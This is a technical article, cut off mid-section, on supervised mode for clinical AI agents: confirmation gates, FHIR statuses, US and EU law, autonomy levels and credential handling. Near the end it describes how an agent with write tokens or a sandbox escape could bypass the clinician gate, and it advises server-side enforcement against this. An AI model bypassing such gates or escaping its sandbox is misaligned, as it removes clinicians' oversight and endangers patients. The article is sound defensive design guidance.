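# Clinician Confirmation of Writes by Clinical AI Agents: Design, Server-Side Enforcement and Limits

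## Clinical AI agents, record writes and supervised mode

A clinical AI agent is a language model that works through a healthcare task in steps by calling software tools. If a doctor asks it to follow up a patient's diabetes, it can look up past blood results, pick the test that is due and fill in the order. Looking up results doesn't change the patient's record, but placing an order does, and other people act on that change by, for example, drawing blood or dispensing a drug. The usual precaution is to let the agent prepare such changes but require a clinician to approve each one before it takes effect. How well this protects patients depends partly on the server software that blocks unapproved changes and partly on how closely the clinician checks each change before approving it.

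### How an order moves through the record

An electronic health record (EHR) is the system that holds a patient's official record, including diagnoses, medications, results and notes. Clinicians also use it to place orders, which are instructions for somebody to do something for the patient.

Suppose a patient needs a haemoglobin A1c test, a routine blood test that shows average blood sugar over the past two to three months. A medical assistant opens the patient's record, selects the test, attaches the diagnosis that justifies it and clicks Pend. The completed order goes to the doctor's inbox, and the laboratory doesn't act on it until the doctor opens it, checks it and clicks Sign. Then the order goes out, someone draws the blood, the laboratory runs the sample and the result is added to the record. Texas Children's Hospital's *Entering and Signing Orders in EpicCare Link* (2020), a training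 sheet for software from Epic, the largest EHR vendor, describes both buttons. A pended order goes automatically to the provider's In Basket and needs a signature before the hospital processes it.

People drafted orders for someone else to sign well before language models could. In *Is order entry a physician-only EHR task?*, the American Medical Association (AMA) advises that trained scribes may enter every type of order at a physician's direction, as long as they leave every order pending for the physician to review and sign. The physician remains responsible for the details. The AMA makes an exception for standing orders, which are signed policies that specify in advance which patients should get which test or vaccine. Under these policies, staff can sign some orders without a cosignature, but not prescriptions, expensive imaging, referrals or procedures.

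Pending an order also has a drawback, because the order is never carried out if nobody signs it. At the University of North Carolina, research coordinators used to prepare orders that the responsible doctors then had to search for in the record of a particular visit. *New Epic@UNC Research Workflow for Pending Orders* (Deen, 2023) announced that the doctor now gets an inbox message, though the order still cannot go ahead without a signature. Putting an AI agent in the coordinator's place creates the same problem, probably with more orders in the queue.

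### Agents, tool calls and FHIR

A language model only produces text. To act, it has to produce a tool call, a structured message that names a function and supplies its parameters, such as "search laboratory results" with a patient's identifier and a test code. Ordinary software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents in a realistic record system, repeats this loop until the model gives a final answer, reaches a step limit or triggers a safeguard. Supervision is possible because the model never accesses the record directly, and the software that runs its tool calls can also block them or store them for later.

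Most of those calls use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the common standard for representing health data and exchanging it between systems. The standards body HL7 publishes it, and the large EHR vendors support it. FHIR divides the record into typed units called resources, and the diabetes example needs three of them:

- The order for the A1c test is a ServiceRequest, which HL7's *Resource ServiceRequest* defines as a record of a request for a service such as a diagnostic investigation, a treatment or an operation. Each one covers a single procedure.
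- The result that comes back is an Observation. So is a blood pressure reading. Oracle's *Create an observation* shows a commercial EHR that accepts new vital signs, laboratory values and imaging observations from outside software.
- If the result is high and the doctor prescribes metformin, the prescription is MedicationRequest. In HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* this covers both the supply of the drug and the instructions for giving it.

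A read fetches resources and changes nothing. A write creates, changes or deletes something in the EHR. Reads normally use the HTTP method GET, while writes use POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE. However, HL7's rules for the interface also allow a search to be sent as a POST, and a single "transaction" can contain many creations and deletions. Software that distinguishes reads from writes by HTTP method alone will therefore misclassify some of them.

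FHIR also has words for the pended and signed states. A request carries a status, and in HL7's code list "draft" means that the request is not yet complete or ready for action, while "active" means that it is in force. A separate field, the intent, distinguishes a proposal from a plan and from an order. HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines* notes that decision-support software will typically produce its requests as drafts with the intent "proposal", which is more or less where an agent's output belongs. The status covers authorisation only. Whether anyone has actually drawn the blood is something other resources track. (These pages mostly describe release 5 of FHIR. The United States mainly runs release 4, and MITRE's *FHIR Versions* expects that to last through 2030, but both releases have the draft and active codes.)

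In FHIR, "draft" is a label, and the standard does not stop software from changing it. HL7's *Pattern Request* states that FHIR imposes no business rules on changes to a request. A generic server could let software alter the patient or the quantity on an order that is already complete, and HL7 leaves it to each server to forbid this. The interface rules likewise leave authorisation and audit to separate security guidance. An agent with write access to a permissive server could therefore turn its own draft into an active order, or create an active order without a draft.

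### Supervised mode

In supervised mode, every write of a defined class that an agent makes must pass a confirmation gate. The gate is a server rule that prevents a write from becoming final without a valid confirmation from an authorised clinician. A hospital might gate prescriptions but not appointment reminders, so saying that an agent runs in supervised mode means little without a list of the gated writes.

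A doctor types a request on the clinician's screen, which passes it to the backend, the server software that sits between the screen, the agent and the EHR. The backend runs the agent and carries out its reads. When the agent calls the tool for ordering an A1c test, the backend stores the order as a proposal, a complete write with no clinical effect yet, instead of forwarding it to the EHR. The screen shows the doctor the proposed order and the patient it is for. The doctor reviews the proposal and can edit, reject or confirm it. If the doctor confirms it, the backend issues a confirmation token, a single-use credential that permits the commit of that exact proposal. The commit makes the proposal final. In this step, the backend checks the token and sends the write to the EHR, and the order becomes active. The backend sends nothing to the EHR if the doctor rejects the proposal or never opens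 it.

The widely used benchmark MedAgentBench sets agents 300 clinical tasks in ten families, five of which can involve a write, such as recording an observation or placing a service request. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) explains that the benchmark never passes these writes to its record server. It checks only that the agent's message is well-formed data, then reports success. Over 1,000 runs, the agents produced 189 ServiceRequests, and the server held none of them afterwards. In supervised mode, an order also has no immediate effect, but the backend should report that it is waiting for a clinician.

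The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) contains the closest published description of supervised mode. It places "draft-and-queue" agents at L3, the top of its autonomy scale, which starts at L0. These agents can plan a task and call approved tools to prepare orders, messages, referrals or documentation, but a clinician must independently review each action before it executes. According to the survey, later systems will carry out some low-risk steps under a policy agreed in advance, without approval for each one.

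Practice seems much the same, at least as of early 2026. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, concluded that agents in healthcare provide tightly bounded assistance and leave judgment and intervention to humans, and that marketing claims go well beyond what has been deployed. One participant, worried about notes rather than orders, said that software writing patient histories straight into the permanent record without oversight would, across enough patients, make "terrible mistakes". The harm from a wrong history comes later, when clinicians rely on it.

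### Products that already draft for a signature

Several products on sale in late 2026 work this way, though their makers are not equally clear about who signs what.

Art is Epic's AI assistant for clinicians. Its charting feature listens to a visit, drafts the note and, in the words of Epic's announcement, "queues up orders" from the conversation. Epic launched it for doctors in February 2026 and for nurses in March (Southwick, *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback*, 2026). By August it was live in more than 70 specialties, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), which says Art drafts the note and prepares other documentation "for the clinician to review".

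Neither the announcement nor the August article states who signs the queued orders. They probably go through Epic's ordinary pend-and-sign step, but this is an inference. The description also comes only from Epic, since Fierce Healthcare was reporting the company's presentation to its customers. Epic's Agent Factory, due for wide release in 2027, lets hospitals build their own agents without writing code. Whoever configures an agent may then make some of the choices about signing, which will make it harder for outsiders to find out who signs.

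Hospitals have also described how their staff use Art to reply to patients. Art reads a patient's message and the relevant parts of the record, then drafts an answer. WashU IT, the technology department at Washington University in St. Louis, states that the AI never sends messages to patients and that a physician or another member of the care team reviews, edits or discards every draft. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, describes the same routine for comments on test results, where Art has helped staff write over 55,000 messages. Both organisations are promoting a tool they have adopted, so they are hardly neutral, but they know how their own staff use it.

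Other vendors include signing as a step in their user instructions. For example, Microsoft's *Transfer and finalize your note in the EHR* tells Dragon Copilot users to review the transferred text in the EHR, make final edits and sign the note.

The most detailed account is *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), which describes Hyperscribe, an agent that turns the audio of a visit into changes to the chart. Shah and Hines both work at Canvas Medical, the EHR company that makes Hyperscribe. The agent transcribes the audio with speaker labels and picks out clinically meaningful instructions. It then fills in the parameters of each instruction, using standard codes for diagnoses and drugs, and converts the result into "commands", structured clinical actions that each make one discrete update to the chart. For example,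 Diagnose adds a condition to the problem list, and Prescribe creates a medication order. Canvas Medical's *Which commands does Hyperscribe support?* also lists laboratory and imaging orders, refills and referrals.

According to Canvas Medical's *Can I edit my note during my Hyperscribe session?*, the user reviews the commands, edits them as needed and commits each one. Canvas Medical's *Introduction to Commands* adds that no command except the reason for the visit is final until someone commits it, and that prescriptions and laboratory orders do not go out before then. Users cannot delete a committed command. They can only mark it as an error, which leaves it in the note with a line through it.

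Those pages are written for clinicians, and the pages for programmers give a different impression. Canvas Medical's *Commands* describes how customer-written software can create many kinds of command and commit them in the same step. Canvas blocks this for prescriptions, referrals and other orders. But a separate function lets software sign an imaging order, an equipment order or a referral, and another lets it send a laboratory order or prescription that already has a signature. So the help pages describe what a Hyperscribe user is meant to do, but the platform does not by itself guarantee that a person did it. Canvas provides a hook that blocks a commit until some condition holds, which a builder could use to require that a person act first.

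Even a confirmation rule that cannot be bypassed does not ensure that clinicians check what they approve. WashU and its partner BJC HealthCare use a tool called Abridge to draft visit notes. WashU IT cites Abridge's figure that 85% of the drafted content remains in the final note, which could result from either good drafts or clinicians barely reading them. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proof of concept for software that checks each of an agent's actions before it runs, warns that human review depends on attention and is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

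Designers of supervised mode therefore need to establish whether a write can become final without a clinician's confirmation, and whether clinicians catch errors when asked to confirm one.

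## Deciding which writes need a clinician's confirmation

To run an agent in supervised mode, a hospital has to document which writes the gate covers. It starts by listing everything the agent can do. Next it marks the actions for which the law already requires a person's signature or review. It then sorts the rest by how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it in time. Clinicians need to help with the sorting, because an engineer can see that a tool adds a diagnosis to the problem list but may not know that hardly anyone checks that list afterwards.

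### Listing what the agent can do

The list of possible writes should come from the agent's tools and credentials, since a product description can omit some of them. A "scheduling assistant" may have credentials that also let it cancel referrals. For each tool, the list records what the tool can create, change or delete, and which people or systems react when it does.

In *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a blog post for the EHR vendors' trade association, Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) describe an agent that handles colonoscopy referrals. It finds an eligible patient, verifies the required information, contacts the patient, offers slots, books one and triggers the preparation instructions. These instructions can include what to eat and which medicines to stop, so they are clinical advice and need their own line on the list, even though a buyer might call the whole process scheduling.

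The writes that most obviously need a clinician's confirmation are those to what the online chapter *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls authoritative records, such as the medication list, the order queue and the problem list. The chapter also describes a middle range of actions that are easier to overlook, such as routing a message to a triage queue or prefilling a request for an insurer to approve treatment. A message sent to the wrong queue can keep a patient waiting even though every clinical fact in the record is correct.

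Writes that clear a pending item should also require a clinician's confirmation. When an agent marks a test result as reviewed, closes a task or cancels an order, it removes the item that would have prompted a person to look.

### What the law already requires

Most of the relevant law predates agents. Roberts and Kowalczyk complain that federal texts and a patchwork of state laws still mostly describe software whose output an expert evaluates. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* adds that existing governance frameworks don't clearly define how human oversight should scale with autonomy. Builders therefore have to apply rules written for people or advisory software.

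In US hospitals that participate in Medicare, 42 CFR 482.24 requires every medical record entry to be dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service. The ordering practitioner must authenticate each order "promptly", although another practitioner responsible for the patient may do so where state law and hospital policy allow it. An agent cannot fill either role because it has no licence.

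The word "promptly" means that the regulation does not by itself require a signature before an order takes effect, so a nurse can act on a doctor's telephone order before the doctor signs it. But a doctor has already made the decision behind a telephone order, while possibly nobody has made the decision behind an agent's order, and a signature the next morning comes too late to stop a wrong dose. Supervised mode is therefore stricter about timing than the federal rule.

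Under Medicare's guidelines for hospital inspectors, a practitioner's failure to object within a set time does not count as authentication. If a backend committed an order after ten minutes without an objection, the hospital would still lack a valid signature.

**Controlled substances.** The Drug Enforcement Administration's rules for electronic prescriptions of drugs such as opioids and stimulants (21 CFR Part 1311) are much more specific. The prescriber must sign with two of three factors: something they know (such as a password), a biometric (such as a fingerprint), and a physical token separate from the computer. Staff may enter the details, but only the prescriber may sign. If anyone changes the required details after the prescriber has marked the prescription as ready, the prescriber must review it again.

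Prescribers also must not let anyone else use their token or password. So a backend that stored a doctor's credentials and signed on the doctor's behalf would break the rules, even if the doctor had just clicked Confirm. The agent can prepare the prescription, but the doctor has to sign it in a prescribing application that meets the federal requirements.

**Decision support software.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices, but Congress has exempted certain decision support tools. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026, explains the conditions for exemption. Among other things, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently. The revision relaxed the FDA's position on software that offers a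 single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

A confirmation gate helps an agent fit this description, because a proposal works as a recommendation until a clinician accepts it. The gate alone isn't enough, since a doctor who sees only a proposed drug and a Confirm button cannot review the basis for the proposal. An agent that commits treatment orders without a clinician is harder to describe as making recommendations, so removing the gate could turn exempt software into a regulated device. That is an inference from the statute's wording, and the guidance is not binding. Software for administrative support, including appointment schedules, has a separate exemption.

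**State laws.** Some states regulate the review directly:

- Texas, under Senate Bill 1188 (in force since September 2025), lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review all records created with it, following the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients about the AI.
- Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates.
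- California's AB 3030 covers messages. Since January 2025, health facilities and practices that use generative AI to send patients clinical information have had to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. The requirement falls away if a licensed or certified provider reads and reviews the message first. It does not cover administrative messages about appointments or bills.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, but for remote biometric identification, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

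An agent that places orders would count as high-risk mainly if it is a medical device that needs outside certification under EU device law. Article 14 does not apply to such products until 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed that date from August 2027. It also postponed the date for separately listed high-risk uses, which include emergency patient triage, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Since the dates have moved once, builders should check the consolidated text before relying on them.

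### Sorting the writes that remain

For many writes, including most messages, appointments and internal tasks, the law does not settle whether a clinician must confirm them. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for agents in kidney medicine, recommends explicit thresholds for which actions run automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which the agent must escalate. The thresholds should depend on the task and on the clinical consequences of an error. The paper's examples of low-risk work include monitoring laboratory values and identifying missing tests.

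*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review, recommends limiting agents according to how consequential and reversible their actions are. It argues that human oversight is most meaningful before a serious or irreversible step and least meaningful when added as a nominal final review.

Whether a write can be reversed depends on when someone notices the error, though. Staff can cancel a wrong blood test with one click, but only before someone draws the blood. They can also stop a wrong prescription in the EHR, but not undo the effects of tablets the patient has already taken. It therefore also matters how soon a write takes effect and whether anyone downstream would catch an error before then. A pharmacist normally checks a new prescription, but nobody has the job of checking a message to a patient.

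These considerations can be turned into a simple rule:

1. If a plausible error could seriously harm the patient, the write goes through the gate, whatever the other answers are.
2. If the possible harm is minor, the write still goes through the gate unless staff can undo it, they have time to do so, and a particular person or role is likely to notice the mistake.
3. If nobody knows the answer, the write goes through the gate until somebody finds out.

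The hospital should classify each type of write by its worst plausible case, since the typical case is usually harmless. Most laboratory orders do little damage, but the category may also include a test that needs a biopsy. If it does, the hospital should split the category using something the server can check, such as a list of permitted test codes. It shouldn't classify writes by the agent's own estimate of the risk, because an agent that has misunderstood the patient will probably misjudge the risk too.

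Some steps also combine actions. If an agent books a colonoscopy and sends the preparation instructions in one step, the whole step needs whichever treatment is stricter, unless the builder separates the two.

### Five levels of autonomy

The outcome of the sorting needs a vocabulary, and Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, offer a useful one. Their viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* describes five levels. For a patient with diabetes, they might look like this:

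- **A0, informational support:** the software displays the patient's past A1c results.
- **A1, advisory decision support:** it points out that a new A1c test is due.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution:** it fills in the order, which goes out only after a clinician authorises it.
- **A3, bounded delegated action:** it places A1c orders itself, within limits that the hospital has set.
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management:** it manages the diabetes over months and changes tests and treatment as results arrive.

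The level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a human authorises the particular case. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly the software influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach and how freely it can change its scope, but these features don't determine its level.

Software moves from A1 to A2 when it starts preparing something executable, and from A2 to A3 when it can execute without a person authorising that case at the time. Supervised mode is A2, so a confirmation gate has to keep the software from moving to A3.

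At A2 the authorisation must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Each of those words excludes some designs that a vendor might still describe as having a human in the loop:

- A countdown that commits the order unless the doctor objects is A3, because silence is not explicit authorisation.
- Review the next morning is also A3, however careful it is, since the order has already gone out.
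- A standing order is A3 when an agent carries it out. The medical staff approved a rule, and nobody authorised the order for this patient.
- Suppose a doctor approves a plan to repeat the A1c in three months and raise the metformin dose if the result is high. The approval covers the test. The dose change depends on a result that nobody has seen, so it needs a new confirmation to stay at A2.

An "approve all" button is harder to classify. A doctor who reads 40 renewals before pressing it has arguably authorised each one, but pressing it without reading them gives explicit approval that is hardly informed. The server receives the same click in both cases, so a system classified as A2 can work much like A3 when doctors are too busy to read what they approve.

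Liu and Liu assign the level to a task and an action within a particular workflow. A product cannot have a single level, because the same agent might send appointment reminders on its own but need a signature for metformin. The level for the same action can differ between departments. An agent may need a doctor's confirmation to order a blood test in a clinic, but not to order the same test under an emergency department's chest-pain protocol. Hospitals can also configure the same product differently.

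*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* treats autonomy and impact as separate axes, because two tools with the same autonomy can differ greatly in how serious their mistakes are. Its example compares an internal administrative summary with an explanation of consent that trial participants will read.

An autonomy level number can mislead buyers if the scale isn't named. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, L3 means that the agent queues actions for a clinician to approve, but in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, Level 3 is where the AI moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated tasks. A vendor could therefore truthfully call a product "level 3" whether or not it waits for a clinician's approval.

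Liu and Liu suggest that hospitals record each agent's permissions and operating conditions in an "automation scope of practice", modeled on the rules that define what a licensed professional may do. They say that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate, and that systems need not all move to higher levels. The article is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that different reviewers would assign the same level to the same system. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of this.

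### Eight common writes

The table applies the sorting rule to a US hospital or clinic. "Confirm" means the write passes through the gate (A2). "Delegable" means the organisation may let the agent commit the write within written limits (A3), if the law and the evidence allow. The table is a starting point for local discussion, and a children's hospital or a cancer centre might reasonably decide some rows differently.

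| Write | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft note, saved unsigned | No gate | The note is not final until a clinician signs it. The EHR must label it clearly as a draft, because colleagues may read it first. |
| Signed note | Confirm | Hospital rules require the responsible person to authenticate it, and later clinicians will rely on it. |
| Problem-list entry | Confirm | A wrong diagnosis can stay for years and influence later treatment. Few people would check it. |
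| Laboratory order | Confirm; delegable for listed tests | An unnecessary A1c test does little harm, and the result returns to the doctor. A standing order may already cover it. |
| New drug | Confirm | Serious harm can begin with the first dose. Controlled substances also need two-factor signing. |
| Renewal | Confirm; delegable only with specific legal authority | A clinician chose the drug earlier, but the patient's kidneys, pregnancy status or other drugs may have changed since. |
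| Message to a patient | Confirm; delegable for fixed administrative templates | The patient may act on it immediately, with no professional in between. |
| Appointment | Delegable for routine visits; confirm urgent bookings and cancellations | Staff can usually move a routine visit. A lost urgent one can delay a diagnosis. |

The draft note is the only write in the table that needs no confirmation, and this exemption depends on the workflow. If nurses routinely act on unsigned notes, the draft already has a clinical effect and the hospital has to treat it differently.

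Builders are most likely to get the rows for messages and appointments wrong. Neither kind of write changes a diagnosis or a dose in the record. FHIR gives them their own resource types, Communication and Appointment, so a gate that covers only orders, drugs and diagnoses will let them through without confirmation.

A message can still change what the patient does. Somebody who reads "your results are fine" may cancel a follow-up visit, and somebody who misreads advice about a blood thinner may stop taking it. The clinic can send a correction, but it cannot know whether the patient has already acted on the original. WashU and Memorial Hermann are right to have staff review each drafted reply before it is sent. In California, this review also removes the need for the AI disclaimer.

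Templates are safer than free text from the agent because a person has approved the wording in advance, and the server can fill in the date and the clinic's address. But a reminder that names an oncology clinic could reveal a diagnosis to someone who shares the patient's phone, so the template needs a review.

With appointments, the main danger is delay. If an agent books a patient with suspected cancer into the first routine slot, six weeks away, the record looks normal and no alert warns staff. Cancelling is more dangerous than booking, because staff may lose track of a patient who has no appointment. Roberts and Kowalczyk expect agents to start with work such as referral intake and outreach, partly because many of the actions are reversible. This is sensible for moving a yearly check-up, but rebooking an urgent referral fixes the mistake only if it happens before the delay harms the patient.

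### Confirm everything, or delegate some of it?

A hospital could avoid most of the work of classifying writes by requiring a clinician to confirm every one. The rule would be easy to explain, and nobody could misclassify an action. *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), the Digital Medicine Society's report for a meeting hosted by the AMA, also notes that legal and professional standards still hold physicians responsible for decisions that AI has influenced, which gives them a good claim to see an action before the agent takes it.

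The same report notes that an early error in a multi-step task can spread through later steps and produce a coherent but wrong plan. Confirming each write gives the clinician several chances to stop the error from spreading. Roberts and Kowalczyk are also concerned about reliability. They cite an evaluation of long healthcare workflows in which agents finished the whole task only a fraction of the time and did worse when they had to repeat it. Agents have improved quickly, so that result may soon be out of date.

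The AMA's leaders mostly argue for keeping physicians in their role. "Physicians have to be in the loop," its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). A resolution submitted to the AMA in March 2026 went further and called for model legislation declaring that AI will not serve as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". It cites an article about Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription pilot.

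However, *The Interposition Problem*, an essay posted on a European Commission discussion site, warns that asking for approval of trivial, reversible actions causes confirmation fatigue. For example, a doctor with half an hour a day to review 60 proposals would have 30 seconds for each. If 45 of them were routine reminders and appointments, letting the agent handle those without confirmation would leave two minutes for each of the other 15. Requiring confirmation of every write rules this out, though it is uncertain whether doctors would use the extra time that way.

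The other argument for delegation is capacity. In an interview in *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, published by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researcher Bergman argues that AI which helps existing clinicians will always be limited by the number of clinicians, and that only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision would add capacity. This argument is strongest where patients would otherwise get no care, and weaker in a hospital where a doctor is already looking at the patient's chart and could confirm an order in a few seconds.

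Healthcare workers seem open to some delegation. In the interview study *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a nurse thought that automatic coordination of next steps would remove much of the organisational work, but still wanted to know what the system had done. The system should therefore report each delegated write to the care team, even when nobody has to approve it.

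The AMA's newer position leaves room for both sides. As Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports, the association's October framework starts from the principle that agents need supporting evidence, and must keep performing well, before they take on clinical functions. Its four questions concern which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for it. This makes delegation conditional, where the March resolution would have ruled out some of it altogether. Asking about tasks and situations also leads to much the same unit as Liu and Liu's task and workflow. (The AMA published a separate framework on liability later that month, which Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, covers.)

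Hospitals already delegate to people through standing orders, under strict conditions. 42 CFR 482.24 requires the medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders to approve each standing order or protocol and review it regularly. The order or protocol must follow nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines. A practitioner must still authenticate the resulting order promptly in the patient's record.

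An agent that follows the same protocol could work under the same conditions, and this is probably the safest place to begin delegating. But a nurse who follows a protocol can see that the patient looks unwell and call a doctor, even if the protocol doesn't mention it, while an agent sees only what is in the record. An agent can also repeat a mistake in hundreds of charts before anyone notices, which no single nurse could do. A hospital that reuses a standing order for an agent should add a limit on the number of writes and a list of conditions that send the case back to a person.

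In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that AI act alone on some patients' cases and only support the clinician on others, according to defined delegation criteria. They apply these criteria to a tool for histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. They expect this approach to perform better overall than existing ways of combining humans and AI, and think it may reduce review time.

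The same idea could refine the table. A hospital might let the agent order A1c tests without confirmation for adults with stable diabetes but still require confirmation for pregnant patients. The difficulty is deciding which cases are routine. If the agent decides, it may mistake an unusual patient for a routine one, and that patient's order then skips review when review is most useful. Criteria that the server can check against the record, such as age or the date of the last test, avoid part of this problem but still fail if the record is wrong.

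Utah has gone furthest. In January 2026 the state and Doctronic announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. It runs under an agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax state rules for companies that test AI products. The terms at launch were narrow:

- The system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs and cannot start a new one.
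- Pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injectable drugs are excluded.
- Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system can renew drugs in that class alone.
- It passes uncertain cases to a physician.

In Liu and Liu's terms, the pilot moves one task to A3, one drug class at a time. Penultimate's *who is responsible when the software acts*, a newsletter article, credits Doctronic with taking responsibility for "a bounded clinical act" when most companies stop at recommendations. The narrow scope is the best feature of the design, because a renewal follows an earlier human decision and the excluded drugs are among those with the greatest potential for misuse.

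Doctronic came to the pilot with a comparison of its system and clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, and reported that the treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of them. This is weaker evidence about renewals than it may seem, because urgent care mostly concerns new complaints. The danger in a renewal is that something has changed since the last prescription, such as a decline in kidney function that the patient doesn't know about.

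The 250 reviewed renewals per class are more relevant, but they are too few to rule out rare errors. Even if physicians found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence limit. For a hospital considering the same step, the most useful results from Utah would be how often physicians overturned renewals in each drug class and what happened to patients after the review stopped.

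## Running the agent behind a backend: identity, credentials and tools

Once a hospital has listed its gated writes, a builder has to connect the agent to the record so that the agent can read what it needs and prepare changes, but never make a gated change itself. The agent connects through the backend, which signs in the doctor, sets which patient the agent is working on, holds the EHR credentials and runs every tool call.

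### From a request to a proposal

Suppose a doctor has a diabetic patient's chart open and types "order an A1c if one is due" into the agent's panel.

1. The backend authenticates the doctor, usually by relying on the sign-in that the doctor has already completed in the EHR.
2. The EHR gives the backend the identifiers of the open patient and the current encounter, which is FHIR's term for a visit or hospital stay. The backend saves both, along with the doctor's identity, in a session on the server.
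3. The backend starts the agent by sending the model the request, some instructions and a list of the tools it may call.
4. The model calls a tool that looks up past results. The backend checks the call, adds the patient's identifier and the EHR credential, fetches the results and returns the relevant ones to the model.
5. The last A1c turns out to be seven months old, so the model calls a tool that proposes a laboratory order. The backend checks the test code, stores the proposal under that patient, encounter and doctor, and replies that the order is waiting for the doctor.
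6. The model writes a short answer, and the backend sends it to the doctor's screen together with the proposal.

HL7's *SMART App Launch*, the standard way to connect an outside app to an EHR, covers the second step. When a doctor opens the app from a chart, the EHR can return the patient and encounter identifiers with the app's access token.

The backend has to record which patient a task is for when the task starts, because agents are slow. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied Scout, a tool at Duke that searches and summarises one patient's record per task. Its median response time over 11 months was 39.9 seconds, and a tenth of tasks took more than two and a half minutes. By the time the agent finishes, the doctor may have opened another patient's chart. If the backend checked which chart was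 open only when the proposal was ready, it could attach the A1c order to the wrong person.

### ChatEHR, a deployed backend that reads

Stanford Health Care has run a backend of this kind since 2025, though only for reading. Its ChatEHR platform lets staff ask questions about a patient's chart from a tab inside Epic. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes four parts:

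- An integration service connects the platform to the EHR. It passes along the user's credentials and the open patient, limits the rate of requests and keeps logs.
- A function server receives each chat request and coordinates the work.
- A data service fetches the record through FHIR.
- A router picks a language model and sends the request through a gateway that Stanford hosts itself, so authorisation and logging for every model happen in one place.

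Stanford first used a reporting database that updates nightly, then moved to FHIR because clinicians need current data. An agent that proposes orders needs current data even more, because it may otherwise propose a test that the laboratory ran that morning. But FHIR does not cover everything. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that referral records and some organ transplant information reach ChatEHR in other formats. A builder who connects only the FHIR data should find out what the agent will miss.

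ChatEHR users also choose how far back the model should look. For an agent that proposes orders, the backend should set this period itself, because a 30-day window would hide an A1c from six weeks ago.

ChatEHR's chat interface answers questions and writes summaries without changing the chart. Its automations, which run fixed prompts over groups of patients, also read records and pass the results to staff. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* lists seven automations, none of which places orders or prescribes drugs. They screen patients for transfer or hospice care, find surgical patients who may need a hospitalist, triage referrals and review bills, among other tasks. *ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* (Tsering, 2026) describes one of the seven, which searches notes for signs of infection and flags patients for quality specialists to review.

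By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and over 150,000 sessions. This usage is good evidence that a hospital can run the reading half of the request path at scale. A supervised agent also needs a store for proposals and a controlled way to commit them, but ChatEHR provides no evidence about either.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

To read from the EHR, software presents an access token, a string of characters that the EHR accepts as proof of permission. In most systems, anyone with a copy can use it until it expires. If a builder puts the token in the model's instructions, the model's provider receives it, the model may repeat it in an answer, and the logs may contain a copy. If the agent can also run code or open network connections, it could use a token with write permission to change the EHR directly, bypassing the confirmation gate.

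Instructing the model to respect permissions is a weak safeguard. Fire Arrow, which sells FHIR server software, argues that the model should never hold the user's token and that the server has to enforce permissions. It warns that an instruction such as "only answer what the user is allowed to see" does not work. This advice doesn't depend on using the company's product. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new model is less prone to breaking out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, but even a rare escape could expose a token. Builders should therefore also keep tokens out of files and settings on the machine where the agent runs code.

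Even with the token hidden from the model, a bug in a tool could send a write to the EHR. A builder can prevent this by giving the software that runs the agent a read-only token. A separate component, which the agent cannot call, then holds the write permission and commits confirmed proposals.

### Whose identity the agent uses

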